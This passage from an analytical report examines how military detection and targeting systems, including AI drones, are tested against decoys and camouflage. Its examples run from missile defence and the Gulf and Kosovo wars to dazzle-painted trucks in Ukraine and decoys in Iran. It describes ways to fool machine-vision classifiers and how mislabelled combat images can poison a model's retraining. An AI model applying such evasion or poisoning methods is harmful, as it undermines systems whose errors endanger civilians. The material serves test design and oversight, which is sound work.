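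Such evidence would be expensive. The Pentagon reportedly wanted 95% confidence that the system would stop 95% of warheads, and its designers expected a single interceptor to succeed about 85% of the time. Sessler and colleagues calculated that confirming even the 85% rate with 95% confidence would take at least 18 tests without a miss, or 47 hits in 50 tests. (The formula used earlier for a run without failure gives 19, because they used a slightly different statistical method.) Testers would need a separate series for each type of countermeasure. Sessler and colleagues estimated a total of at least 100 tests, which would cost about $5 billion if each cost half as much as the 1999 test.

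The plan was to reach 95% by firing up to four interceptors at each warhead. If each has an 85% chance of hitting and their failures are independent, all four miss only about once in 2,000 attempts. But a balloon that fools one kill vehicle will probably fool three more of the same design, so extra interceptors protect poorly against decoys, even though they protect well against independent faults such as loose wires.

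### Later tests and the latest assessments

The agency's tests became more demanding. In 2017 it intercepted an intercontinental-class missile target for the first time. Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat* reports that the agency's director, Vice Admiral Jim Syring, called the test realistic and said it replicated a threat the agency was worried about. The agency says that in 2019 it fired two interceptors at one target, and that the first hit the dummy warhead and the second hit the most threatening object it could find among what was left. Public accounts give little detail about the decoys in these tests, so outsiders can't judge how hard it was to tell the warhead from the decoys.

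A new radar in Alaska, built to help tell warheads from other objects, tracked its first live target of this class in 2025. DVIDS's *Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) successfully tracks ballistic missile during test (FTX-26a)* describes a target that flew more than 2,000 kilometres while the defence system simulated an interception. This was a good test of tracking and of passing data between radars and interceptors. It couldn't test the final choice between objects because no real kill vehicle was in flight.

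Official and outside assessments now differ less than their tone suggests. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a chapter of its annual report published in March 2026, says the system has demonstrated an ability to defend the United States against a small number of missiles with "simple countermeasures". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome*, which assesses the larger missile shield now being planned, says that the existing system has not been reliable even in carefully scripted tests and that separating warheads from decoys "remains unsolved". Both can be right, because a system can demonstrate an ability without being reliable, and success against simple decoys doesn't show that it can handle difficult ones.

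The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticised these programmes for decades. DOT&E, which has no such history, makes some of the same complaints about the tests. It finds that they have not varied countermeasures, jamming and the number of missiles in an attack enough. The agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a new capability rather than to be realistic. DOT&E has reported every year since 2021 that enemy missiles are developing faster than the agency's targets and models. In fiscal year 2024 the agency stopped funding a detailed simulation of the whole system, and DOT&E says nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without one.

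The Arms Control Association's *For Missile Defense, "It Depends" Is Not Good Enough* quotes a 2012 National Research Council study that found "no static answer" to whether missile defence works against decoys. The study found that the outcome depends on what each side spends and what it knows about the other's system. According to the association's *Report Critiques U.S. Missile Defense*, the council also expected effectiveness against decoys to vary with time as each side adapts. The truck detector's repainting cycle leads to the same conclusion. The association, which is sceptical of missile defence, found the study's answer unsatisfying.

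### Decoys of unknown design

The truck detector and the kill vehicle can both measure differences between objects, but they also need information about which difference marks the real target. If the enemy designed its decoys in secret, measuring one's own decoys cannot provide that information.

When a defence can't tell objects apart, it has to attack all of them or guess. The United States has 44 interceptors of this type. If it fired four at each object, as the Pentagon planned in 2000, a single missile with one warhead and ten convincing balloons would use up all of them. A drone unit that can't tell trucks from dummies has a milder version of the problem. If the crews build three plywood dummies for each truck, about three quarters of the unit's weapons will hit dummies.

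DOT&E recommends "parametric" targets, whose features testers can vary methodically, so that they don't have to guess one enemy design. Testers could do the same with dummy trucks by changing their size, surface and temperature in steps and recording where the detector starts to confuse them with real ones. When a new dummy appears, testers can measure it and use these results to judge whether the detector is likely to mistake it for a real truck. The results don't help if the new dummy differs in some feature that nobody thought to vary.

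Physical limits help here, as they did with paint. In a 1999 radar test at Kwajalein, a Pacific atoll, the warhead's reentry vehicle survived the return to the atmosphere but the lightweight replicas did not. Air separates heavy objects from light ones, whatever the attacker has painted on them. But the kill vehicle has to choose its target in space, before the air separates the objects. A drone watching a road may have more time. A truck that leaves deep tracks and drives away is probably not a plywood dummy, although a patient enemy could tow some of its dummies.

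### Two opponents who were free to improvise

People can invent tricks that no programmer put into a simulator, so armed forces also ask their own soldiers to play the enemy. The most famous dispute over such an exercise followed Millennium Challenge 2002, in which the US combined live forces with computer simulation. The exercise cost about $250 million and involved more than 13,000 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the "Red" force of a fictional country in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the American "Blue" side couldn't intercept them. As Blue's fleet approached, Red attacked first with missiles and small boats and sank 16 ships in the simulation.

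The organisers restored the ships and carried on. By Van Riper's account, they then told Red to leave some of its air defences exposed and forbade it to fire on aircraft bringing Blue's troops ashore. He gave up command of Red and complained that they had scripted the rest of the exercise to make Blue's new ideas look successful. Senior officers denied rigging it and argued that thousands of people had assembled to try out many things, so stopping after a few days would have wasted the opportunity. The organisers later acknowledged in their own report that they had constrained Red until the outcome was scripted.

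Restarting the exercise was reasonable, but Blue's eventual victory shouldn't count as evidence that its ideas worked against a free opponent. Red's opening success is limited evidence too, because it happened once and the simulation determined how many missiles got through. If that part of the simulation was badly wrong, a real fleet might have lost fewer ships, or more. Still, the attack revealed a plausible danger that Blue's plan hadn't dealt with, and the organisers could have investigated it further.

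The other exercise was much smaller. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, described it in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it. DARPA's Squad X programme was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad, and Marines walked around in front of it for six days to supply training data. On the seventh day, the engineers challenged eight Marines to touch the system's robot without being detected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind the branches of a fir tree.

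Eight successes out of eight put the system's detection rate against such tricks below about 31% with 95% confidence, by the formula for a run without failure. At least two pairs of Marines worked together, so there may have been only six independent attempts, which would raise the limit to 39%. Both limits assume that the attempts were a fair sample of some set of tricks, and it's hard to say what that set would be.

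There is also little public evidence about the test. Phil Root, a DARPA official, told the story to Scharre. Business Insider adds that the robot stood in a traffic circle, but its account is based on Scharre's book, so it isn't independent confirmation. Neither article gives the system's detection rate for people walking normally, its false-alarm rate or the methods of the other three Marines. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result didn't indicate what AI could do even in 2023, and models have improved greatly since.

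The Marines had spent six days in front of the system and knew that its training data showed them walking but not somersaulting. An enemy would rarely know the training data so well. But the Marines had only a day to prepare, no copy of the program and only the equipment they could find nearby. Some of their methods would be useless in war, since a human guard would probably notice Marines giggling inside a box. The trial tested only the detector, and a squad with both a detector and a guard would be harder to approach.

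### What changes the worth of a surrogate enemy

A stand-in for the enemy that defeats a system can refute a claim about it, even if the stand-in doesn't closely resemble the real enemy. Eight Marines with a box and a tree refuted the claim that this system would detect people approaching by any method. The result would apply in war if an enemy, who could easily get cardboard, could do the same things under similar conditions.

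A surrogate's defeat, like a failed laboratory attack, is weaker evidence than a success, and its value depends partly on how long the surrogate tried. Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that the truck detector has a serious weakness, and that a red team would have a 20% chance each month of finding the weakness if it exists. The probability of a weakness falls only to 44% if the team finds nothing in one month, but to 6% if it finds nothing in a year.

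That calculation assumes that the team can find any weakness the detector might have. If half of the possible weaknesses are beyond the team's skill, the probability of a weakness is still about 35% after a year without success, and it will never fall below a third, however long the team continues. To lower it further, testers need people with different skills.

In the 1990s the Pentagon set up a red team of this kind against its missile defences, the Countermeasures Hands-On Program. Young engineers and officers without special training in missile defence built countermeasures from public information and commercial parts, and each project normally lasted nine to twelve months. Sessler and colleagues thought the idea valuable but pointed out several limits, including that participants couldn't consult outside engineers, although a real attacker would have experienced ones, and that most participants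 left after one project. A hostile state can probably build any countermeasure that such a team can, and may also be able to build some that the team fails to build.

The programme also lacked independence, because the organisation developing the missile defences controlled its money, staff and direction. Managers who need successful tests have little reason to fund the people most likely to make them fail. The programme's budget was due to fall from about $4.5 million in fiscal year 1999 to $3.3 million the next year. A single intercept test cost about $100 million at the time. Sessler and colleagues recommended moving the work to a separate agency such as DARPA and having an independent panel review the tests. A red team that wants to embarrass the developers can also be unfair, for example by using equipment that no enemy could afford. The panel can use the threat model as a standard for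 settling disputes over what is fair.

Regular training could give testers more time and more varied opponents. The Defense Science Board's *Test and Evaluation* (2024) recommends continuous testing and closer links between testing and training. If every unit that trains with the truck detector also spends a day trying to hide from it, hundreds of drivers will try their own ideas, and some will know tricks that engineers don't. Somebody has to record every attempt, including the failures.

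Organisers will always have to forbid some moves, because soldiers can get hurt and live jamming can endanger airliners. They should list each forbidden move as untested in the test report and give the reason. If referees restart an exercise after the opponent wins, the report should give the first result separately from the later ones. A commander can then see whether the system beat a tactic or the referees ruled it out.

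## What combat has shown, from the Gulf War to Ukraine and Iran

Combat records avoid the main weakness of exercises, because no referee restrains the enemy in a war. But even after a battle, attackers often don't know how many trucks the enemy had parked or which were dummies, whereas testers on a range know both. Two of the best-documented cases, the Gulf War of 1991 and the Kosovo war of 1999, predate modern image recognition. After each war, investigators compared official claims of success with evidence from the ground.

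### Patriot and the Scuds that broke up

US engineers developed the Patriot missile system to shoot down aircraft and later adapted it to intercept short-range ballistic missiles. In 1991 it became the first missile defence used in combat. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) estimates that about 80 Iraqi missiles came down in or near Israel and Saudi Arabia, and that Patriot units fired at about 44 of them.

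The missiles were Soviet-designed Scuds. Iraqi engineers had lengthened the fuel tanks and cut the warhead to about 300 kilograms, which doubled the range to 600 kilometres. But the modified missiles came down faster and usually broke apart in the atmosphere, so the warheads arrived with a stream of debris. The debris acted as decoys, though Iraq doesn't seem to have planned this, and during the war the Israelis looked for ways to stop wasting Patriots on it.

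Patriot's designers had prepared for Soviet missiles that were slower than Scuds. Davis (1992), of the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, testified in *Operation Desert Storm* that the Army and its contractor adapted the software to Scuds in less than a week. They changed it twice more after the fighting began, once to reduce false targets.

The Army lowered its official success rate for Patriot from 96% in March 1991 to 69% that May and 59% in April 1992. GAO found that the evidence didn't support one estimate of about 70%. A laboratory report behind that estimate counted a warhead as destroyed unless someone found damage from it on the ground, although some units never looked. The report covered only about a third of the engagements in Saudi Arabia. One engineer did the fieldwork, often after troops had filled in the craters, and one photograph of a supposedly disabled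 warhead showed a fuel tank.

An assumption like this can greatly inflate a score. Suppose a defence destroys one warhead in ten. If investigators search a third of the sites perfectly and count every other site as a success, they will report a success rate of 1/3 × 10% + 2/3 × 100% = 70%. The Army also had other evidence, so this example doesn't explain its figure.

A later review, GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead, such as Patriot fragments in a recovered Scud, in about 9% of engagements, or roughly four out of 44. Another 16% had weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close. The true success rate could be higher than 9%, because a Patriot could destroy a warhead without leaving proof. Better records might have established the rate, but crews didn't routinely run data recorders, apparently because the Army feared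 the recorders would cause malfunctions.

Some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also broke up, and their warheads landed as duds or only partly burned, which weakens the case further. When a Patriot had been fired at a Scud that failed this way, analysts could score the failure as a kill.

Other assessments were much lower than the Army's. Moshe Arens, a former Israeli defence minister, said that Patriots had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. Theodore Postol and George Lewis, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied television footage and found no unambiguous evidence that Patriots had destroyed even one warhead. According to GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992), Postol relied heavily on 140 news videos. *Response to Science & Global Security Article*, a reply co-written by employees of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, objected that Postol and Lewis had defined success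 so strictly that they were virtually certain to find total failure.

Sullivan and colleagues, who had served on an American Physical Society panel on the dispute, reviewed the technical objections to the video analysis and found them largely unconvincing. They did not score the engagements themselves, and the Army kept its individual scores classified. The 96% claim is clearly wrong, but the surviving evidence isn't enough to establish a precise figure.

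At Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, a Patriot battery failed to track a Scud because of a software error rather than debris. The error grew the longer the system ran. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) reports that the battery had been running for over 100 hours and searched for the missile in the wrong place. An ordinary endurance test could have revealed this fault without any model of the enemy.

### Claims and wrecks in Kosovo

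NATO aircraft bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999. Pilots generally stayed at medium altitude to avoid air defences, and cloud often hid the ground. Yugoslav troops in Kosovo hid their vehicles under trees and in villages, and built decoys. The Independent reported that they made dummy tanks from black logs and old lorry wheels, and put up a plastic bridge 300 metres from a real one. NATO "destroyed" the plastic bridge many times. A pilot who flew in the campaign wrote in a 2019 NDU Press article that decoys became more common as the war went on.

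The US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave figures for Yugoslav losses as the bombing ended, and NATO's military headquarters revised them that September. *Newsweek* later published much lower figures from a leaked document and accused the Air Force of a cover-up.

| Source of the figures | Tanks and self-propelled artillery | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs of Staff, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
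| NATO headquarters, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) denied that anyone had suppressed a report. According to *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks*, in the same magazine, the leaked document was a working draft by the team that examined strikes on mobile targets, and analysts later combined its data with other evidence.

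Much of the gap comes from what each side counted. NATO counted "successful strikes", in which an aircraft had delivered a weapon on an apparently valid target and at least two kinds of source confirmed it. The lower figures counted destroyed equipment found on the ground. NATO's own assessors found only 26 wrecks in the tank category, compared with 93 successful strikes. They said Yugoslav troops had quickly removed damaged equipment. But the ground team found no drag marks, and the troops had few heavy transporters, which they would have had to use under air attack. Some tanks may have survived a near miss or driven away with minor damage.

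A letter in Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes the ground team's conclusion that pilots had probably also mistaken other military vehicles, and even many civilian ones, for tanks or personnel carriers.

NATO's two-source rule offers little protection against a good dummy. A pilot who bombs one may report a tank, and the cockpit video may seem to show a tank too, so both sources can be wrong for the same reason. An inspector who walks up to the target and finds logs provides much better evidence, because the dummy doesn't look real up close.

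Official Yugoslav figures don't settle the question either. In its annual arms-control declarations, Yugoslavia reported 1,025 tanks in 1999 and 1,016 in 2000. That drop of nine is smaller than the number of wrecks NATO had found. Yugoslavia may have misreported its holdings, and armies can gain or lose tanks for reasons other than combat.

General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, argued that the bombing had made Yugoslav equipment ineffective by keeping it in hiding. This is a fair point about what to measure, since hidden tanks can do little fighting. But the bombing had not achieved this in April, when it mattered most. Yugoslav forces carried out large-scale ethnic cleansing that month with little hindrance from NATO.

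### Striped trucks in Ukraine

In late May 2026, photographs of vividly painted Russian army trucks began appearing on social media. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, described two patterns, one with fairly straight zebra stripes and the other with leaf-like swirls. Both covered most of the truck, including the wheels and tyres. In the First World War, the British navy painted ships in similar "dazzle" patterns to make it harder for submarine crews to judge the ships' range and course.

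Ukraine was then attacking Russian supply trucks up to 200 kilometres behind the front with drones, some of which use machine vision. Outside experts infer that the paint was meant to stop those drones from recognising the trucks. Humphreys told RFE/RL that the paint takes a truck outside the classifier's training data, which makes it a distribution shift that the enemy chose. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from Humphreys's Radionavigation Laboratory, adds that machine-vision models often depend on very specific features, which makes them brittle when someone covers those features.

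Loosening the classifier until it marks anything shaped like a truck would put civilians at risk, because Ukraine attacks on roads they also use. De Cubber told RFE/RL that a classifier trained on military buses should not also mark school buses. Retraining on pictures of the new paint is safer but takes time.

A spokesperson for Brave1, Ukraine's defence-technology body, told RFE/RL that Russia keeps trying new camouflage and Ukraine keeps adjusting to it, but declined to give specifics. This fits the repainting cycle described earlier, but outsiders can't estimate how long a test score for these drones would stay valid without knowing how quickly each side responds. The two patterns don't show how quickly the Russians respond either, because the swirls may be a reply to retrained drones, or two workshops may have chosen different designs at about the same time.

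Newdick gives several reasons why the paint might fail. It may barely show up on infrared cameras, especially at longer wavelengths, and it makes a truck far more conspicuous to a person watching the video. Ukraine could also train drones to look for the patterns, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them and any striped truck would be hostile. Paint that worked at first could then make trucks easier to find.

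There appears to be no public measurement of the effect. To tell from photographs of destroyed trucks whether the paint works, does nothing or attracts attacks, analysts would also need to know what share of all trucks on those roads have stripes. Suppose 5 of 100 destroyed trucks have stripes. If 5% of all trucks on those roads do, striped and plain trucks are being destroyed at the same rate. If 20% do, a striped truck is only about a fifth as likely to be destroyed as a plain one. If 2% do, it is about two and a half times as likely.

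Even if we knew what share of trucks had stripes, we would have to compare similar journeys to measure the stripes' effect. Crews may paint the trucks that travel the most dangerous roads, or the painted trucks may belong to units that also use jammers and drive at night. The camouflage trials described earlier could at least compare painted and unpainted vehicles in the same place.

### How much the drones did for themselves

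Whether paint can protect a truck depends partly on whether software or a person chooses the target. The Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, found in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale by early June 2025. It reported that many drones with machine vision could lock on to a target an operator had selected and follow it if the signal failed, but couldn't tell targets apart on their own. There were reported exceptions. Russia was testing small groups of drones that could reportedly select targets and strike without human approval, and Ukraine had tried a "mother drone" that could find targets for the two attack drones it carried.

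Drones could not reliably lock on to targets. In footage published in January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The footage doesn't show that anyone deceived the drone. In May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer said that the cameras on small attack drones couldn't recognise targets 500 metres away.

The Hornet, a US-made drone used in the attacks on Russian trucks, reportedly has a "choose-and-forget" mode. The operator picks an object, which AI may have flagged, and the drone attacks it. Some experts have suggested that the Hornet can find and strike targets by itself, but Brave1's spokesperson said that a human always authorises the strike. In July 2026 the Radionavigation Laboratory wrote that remote human operators were still flying battlefield drones.

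Stripes could therefore work at some stages of an attack and fail at others. Suppose the software flags only 40% of striped trucks, and an operator watching the video notices half of the trucks it misses. Together they find 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%. If the operator has to watch several drones and notices only a tenth of the missed trucks, they find 46%. With the same paint and software, the share of trucks found depends heavily on how much attention the operator can give each drone.

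### Decoy drones, inflatable tanks and mannequins

Russia also sends unarmed drones with its attack drones to draw Ukrainian fire. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes foam and wooden models whose radar echoes resemble those of armed drones. According to media reports, these decoys make up half of the drones in the swarms. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million.

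The cost of shooting down a decoy matters as much as the decoy's quality. If 50 decoys cost a total of $500,000 and each one draws a $500,000 missile, Ukraine spends $25 million. With interceptor drones at $2,500 each, it would spend $125,000, less than the decoys cost. Neither calculation shows how often radar operators or software mistake a decoy for an armed drone, because an air-defence crew may recognise a decoy and still shoot it down to be safe.

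Maurin fought in Ukraine and once pretended over the radio to be in a trench, which led Russian soldiers to come out and check it. That episode shows deception working on people, but Maurin calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". Maurin also acknowledges in the article that a classifier trained on confirmed examples will learn to label a known fake. Maurin now runs a company that develops decoys and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

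On the ground, Russia uses inflatable decoys of aircraft, tanks and air-defence launchers. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026) reports that a Chinese company advertises models that imitate the heat and radio signals of real equipment, though this is the seller's claim and not a test result. Ukraine also builds decoys from wood and other cheap materials.

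Import figures give only a rough idea of how many inflatables Russia has. Brüggmann (2026), in *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg*, reports that Russia has imported about 110 million euros' worth, mostly from China. Militarnyi puts the figure at at least 10 billion rubles, probably from the same trade data, but warns that the customs code also covers civilian inflatables and other sports and tourism equipment. Spending on decoys could therefore be much lower.

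Miller (2026), in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, reports that Russia has also used mannequins. The claim that an AI system could mistake one for a soldier is plausible, but no error rate is given.

For each of these countermeasures, evidence of its purpose and use is much better than evidence of its effect:

| Countermeasure | Apparent purpose | Evidence of use | Evidence of effect |
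|---|---|---|---|
| Striped and swirled paint | Keep machine vision from recognising trucks | Photographs of several trucks | Expert opinion; no published detection rates |
| Decoy drones | Draw interceptors away from armed drones | Reports that they make up half of some swarms | Cost comparisons; no published rate of mistaken identity |
| Inflatable equipment | Draw reconnaissance and weapons | Confirmed use; uncertain import totals | Sellers' claims; no published count of wasted weapons |
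| Mannequins | Draw attacks away from soldiers | Press reports | No published error rate |

Better data may exist in secret, since Ukraine has good reason not to tell Russian crews which patterns defeat its drones, and Russia has good reason not to reveal which ones fail.

### Decoys and disputed counts in Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and claims about Iranian decoys soon spread online. Many of the most widely shared pictures were fakes. *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI* (Manojlović, 2026) examined a supposed satellite picture of a bomb crater where an aircraft had been painted on the ground. A detection tool found that the picture contained an invisible watermark from one of Google's AI models. Some people suspected that a helicopter in an Israeli strike video was a decoy, but no official has confirmed this.

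Proving that a picture is fake doesn't settle whether the event happened. The National's *Inflatable tanks and cardboard ayatollahs* (2026) identified videos of Iranian inflatable tanks as AI fakes. It also quotes Jeremy Binnie, of the defence intelligence company Janes, on an AI-made picture of damage to a US naval base in Bahrain that turned out to be fairly accurate. Binnie said that the US government had in effect told commercial satellite companies not to release pictures of the conflict, which left outside analysts with fewer ways to check.

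The evidence for decoys among Iran's missile launchers is better, though still indirect. The Soufan Center's *Iran’s Missile and Drone Arsenal Remains Potent* (2026) cites reports that some of the launchers destroyed were probably decoys. Militarnyi's *US Intelligence*, citing the New York Times, reports that decoys and deep caves kept analysts from establishing Iran's exact losses. Neither source gives the number of decoys hit or says whether AI chose them as targets.

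The attackers used decoys too. Ynet's *Not just missiles and jets* reports that the United States and Israel put out inflatable aircraft before their first strikes to mislead Iranian analysts studying satellite pictures. The decoys may have helped the attack surprise Iran, but misleading public statements about negotiations may have helped too, so the attack doesn't show how much the decoys contributed.

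Official figures for Iran's launcher losses differed widely even without decoys. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* cites an Israeli claim that 70% of Iran's launchers were disabled by the sixteenth day. After five weeks, US intelligence assessed that about half were still intact, while Israeli officials said 20% to 25% were still operational. Israel Hayom's *50% of Iran's missile launchers remain intact* (2026) explains that Israel counted launchers trapped in tunnels as losses, while the United States counted them as intact. If that was the only difference, 25% to 30% of the launchers were trapped but not destroyed.

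Whether to count a buried launcher depends on how long it stays buried. According to US intelligence reports, Iran reopened some bombed sites within hours. Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026) reports that by early May Iran had restored access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz. Israel's lower figure may have been right only for a short time after the strikes.

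Counting launches doesn't reliably show how many launchers survive, because a low rate of fire can mean either that few are left or that their crews are waiting. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in March that Iranian missile attacks on US forces had fallen by 90%, but US officials also believed that Iran was deliberately firing slowly to preserve its stock.

Press reports blame one widely reported targeting failure in this war, the strike on a school in Minab, on outdated intelligence and over-reliance on AI, not Iranian deception. A test with excellent dummy launchers would not reveal that a target list was based on outdated intelligence. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control.

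### Why combat is not a clean test

Sullivan and colleagues considered the Gulf War record much larger and more realistic than anything a test range could produce. The best argument for learning from combat is that the opponent is real, so no one has to guess its tactics. But a tester can calculate a detector's accuracy only by comparing its outputs with what was actually there, which a wartime enemy is also trying to hide.

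Misses are especially hard to count. Suppose 100 striped trucks drive down a road, and the truck detector marks 40 of them and nothing else. Its log will contain 40 correct marks and no trace of the 60 trucks it missed, so analysts will see a perfect record even though the detection rate was 40%. They might find some of the missed trucks in the recorded video, but only if someone looks and recognises them.

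Dummies cause the opposite mistake. Suppose analysts collect 100 pictures labelled "truck" from strike videos, but 20 show plywood dummies that burned convincingly. A detector that marks only the 80 real trucks will score 80%, while one that also marks every dummy will score 100%. If the force uses these scores to choose between them, it will pick the detector that dummies can fool.

Retraining on these pictures can build the deception into the model. If engineers label plywood dummies as trucks, the model learns to identify dummies as trucks, and if they miss striped trucks and label the pictures as empty road, it learns to ignore striped trucks. The enemy can cause both errors just by putting these objects in front of the cameras, without breaking into the training system.

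Commanders and manufacturers also choose which results to publish. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) found that many claims by manufacturers and the Pentagon about advanced weapons in the Gulf War were overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data or impossible to verify. Drone units also have reasons to post successful strikes and leave out failures. In the Lancet-3 footage that the Institute for the Study of War reviewed, the drones hit some artillery but did not attack camouflaged targets. Their operators may have avoided such targets, attacked them and failed, or not published videos of those attacks.

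Forces can reduce these problems by checking a random sample instead of the strikes with the clearest video. If ground teams or closer drones inspect 50 randomly chosen marks and find 10 dummies, the share of dummies among all the marks is probably between about 10% and 34%. To estimate misses, a second team could search some of the same roads without seeing the detector's marks. If it finds 60 trucks and the detector had marked 24 of them, the detector finds about 40% of the trucks on those roads, as long as the second team's trucks aren't unusually easy or hard for it to detect.

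Both checks take drones and people away from other work, and inspectors often can't reach targets behind enemy lines. When analysts can't confirm what a weapon hit, they should label the picture "unknown" and keep it out of both the training set and the score. The score will then cover fewer strikes, and probably easier ones, so analysts should also report the number of unconfirmed strikes.

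## Official test rules and the argument from test results to fielding

A military must decide whether to field a new weapon before the weapon has a combat record. Government rules set out which tests must be done before that decision and who judges the results.

### What the US directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, covers armed systems that select or attack targets with some independence. It requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that these systems will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The directive doesn't set a numerical threshold for sufficient confidence or list the countermeasures, so two test teams could both follow it while testing against quite different camouflage nets and paints.

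The directive's requirements for the truck detector depend on what the drone does with the trucks it marks. The directive doesn't cover an unarmed drone that only reports trucks. If an operator picks a truck and the drone attacks it, the drone is semi-autonomous and needs realistic testing. If the drone picks and attacks trucks by itself, three senior officials must also approve it before formal development and again before fielding. Some systems are exempt from this approval, such as supervised systems that defend bases against incoming attacks. All three drones could carry the same program and make the same mistakes. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

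The directive also requires a new senior review for a modified version of an approved autonomous weapon if its algorithms, or the countermeasures its developers expect, differ enough to put it outside the original approval. Read literally, this could cover a detector that engineers have retrained to recognise stripes, but not an unchanged detector when striped trucks start to appear. For the unchanged detector, a separate rule requires the armed services to watch for changes in the operational environment that call for more testing. This safeguard is weaker because somebody has to notice the stripes and then decide that they matter.

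These rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the first fixed revision cycle for a policy that dates from 2012. In late July Just Security still described the update as pending. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the memorandum also orders a classified annex, so outsiders may not see all of the new policy. Congress is also considering a defence bill that would turn some of the directive's test rules into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Pentagon would have to tell Congress about incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing.

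### A test set that developers never see

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is more specific. It adds a fourth set of pictures, the independent test dataset, to the three that developers normally keep for training, adjusting and measuring a model. Testers withhold this set from the developers and should enlarge it over time. It must represent real operations, share no examples with the other three sets, and include kinds of example not found in the training data.

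Withholding the test pictures prevents developers from picking the version that happens to score best on them, which can inflate a score by many points. It protects much less against enemy deception, because the testers choose the unfamiliar examples and the manual tells them to base the set on existing scenarios, such as those used in defence planning. If nobody has thought of stripes, the set won't contain any. Testers should also report the score on unfamiliar examples separately.

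The manual suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the operational environment. These checks help with weather and terrain, but not with deceptive paint patterns that nobody has photographed yet.

Testers must also try to evade the model, poison its data and extract information from it. Under the manual, test organisations seek contract terms that give them the model's design and trained weights. This could be the most important rule here, because a red team without the weights may give a weak model a good score.

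The manual doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, or to generative AI, which produces text, images or plans. The department intends to add them when test procedures mature. The manual covers the truck detector, which learned from labelled pictures, but not an agent built on a language model that advises a command post, although more general test rules still apply to such an agent. In June 2026, eighteen months after the manual left out this kind of AI, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which uses AI agents to scan intelligence and present options to commanders. Richard and colleagues report that the department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" in its announcement.

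The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems has a short section on adversarial testing. It recommends that testers use simulated enemy forces and attack the system repeatedly by varied methods, adapting the attacks as they learn about the system. It also recommends that red teams keep attacking a system after it enters service. This is sound advice, but it isn't binding, and the section sets no minimum effort for the attackers. A contractor could run a weak attack for an afternoon and truthfully report that the system had passed adversarial testing.

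### British rules and the legal review of weapons

The UK Ministry of Defence published its main directive on AI, Joint Service Publication 936, in November 2024. It applies to defence AI in general, including generative AI, and concentrates on responsibility. Each defence organisation appoints a senior officer to answer for its use of AI, and teams have to assess a system's risks and manage them throughout its life. Under the US manual, the truck detector's testers would lock away a set of pictures for testing, while under the British directive they would mostly have to show the people it specifies that their testing is proportionate to the risk. The British directive is easier to apply to a new kind of AI, but it leaves more to the team's judgement.

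Lawyers use test results too. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The UK is a member and the United States is not, but US policy also requires legal reviews. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, the Pentagon's General Counsel coordinates on these reviews under Directive 3000.09.

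It is not unlawful for a detector to miss enemy trucks, so the detection rate matters little to the lawyers. They need to know what else the drone might attack, because a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective is unlawful everywhere. The acceptance test is little help with this because its 9,000 pictures without an enemy truck contained no trucks of any kind. The 2% false-alarm rate therefore doesn't show how often the detector would mark a farmer's truck as an enemy one.

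Suppose testers show the drone 300 civilian lorries and it marks 60 as enemy trucks. A reviewer could reasonably conclude that the drone may attack by itself on a closed military road, but that an operator must confirm every target on a road shared with civilian traffic. If it marked none of the 300, its error rate would probably be below 1%, but only for lorries like those in the test.

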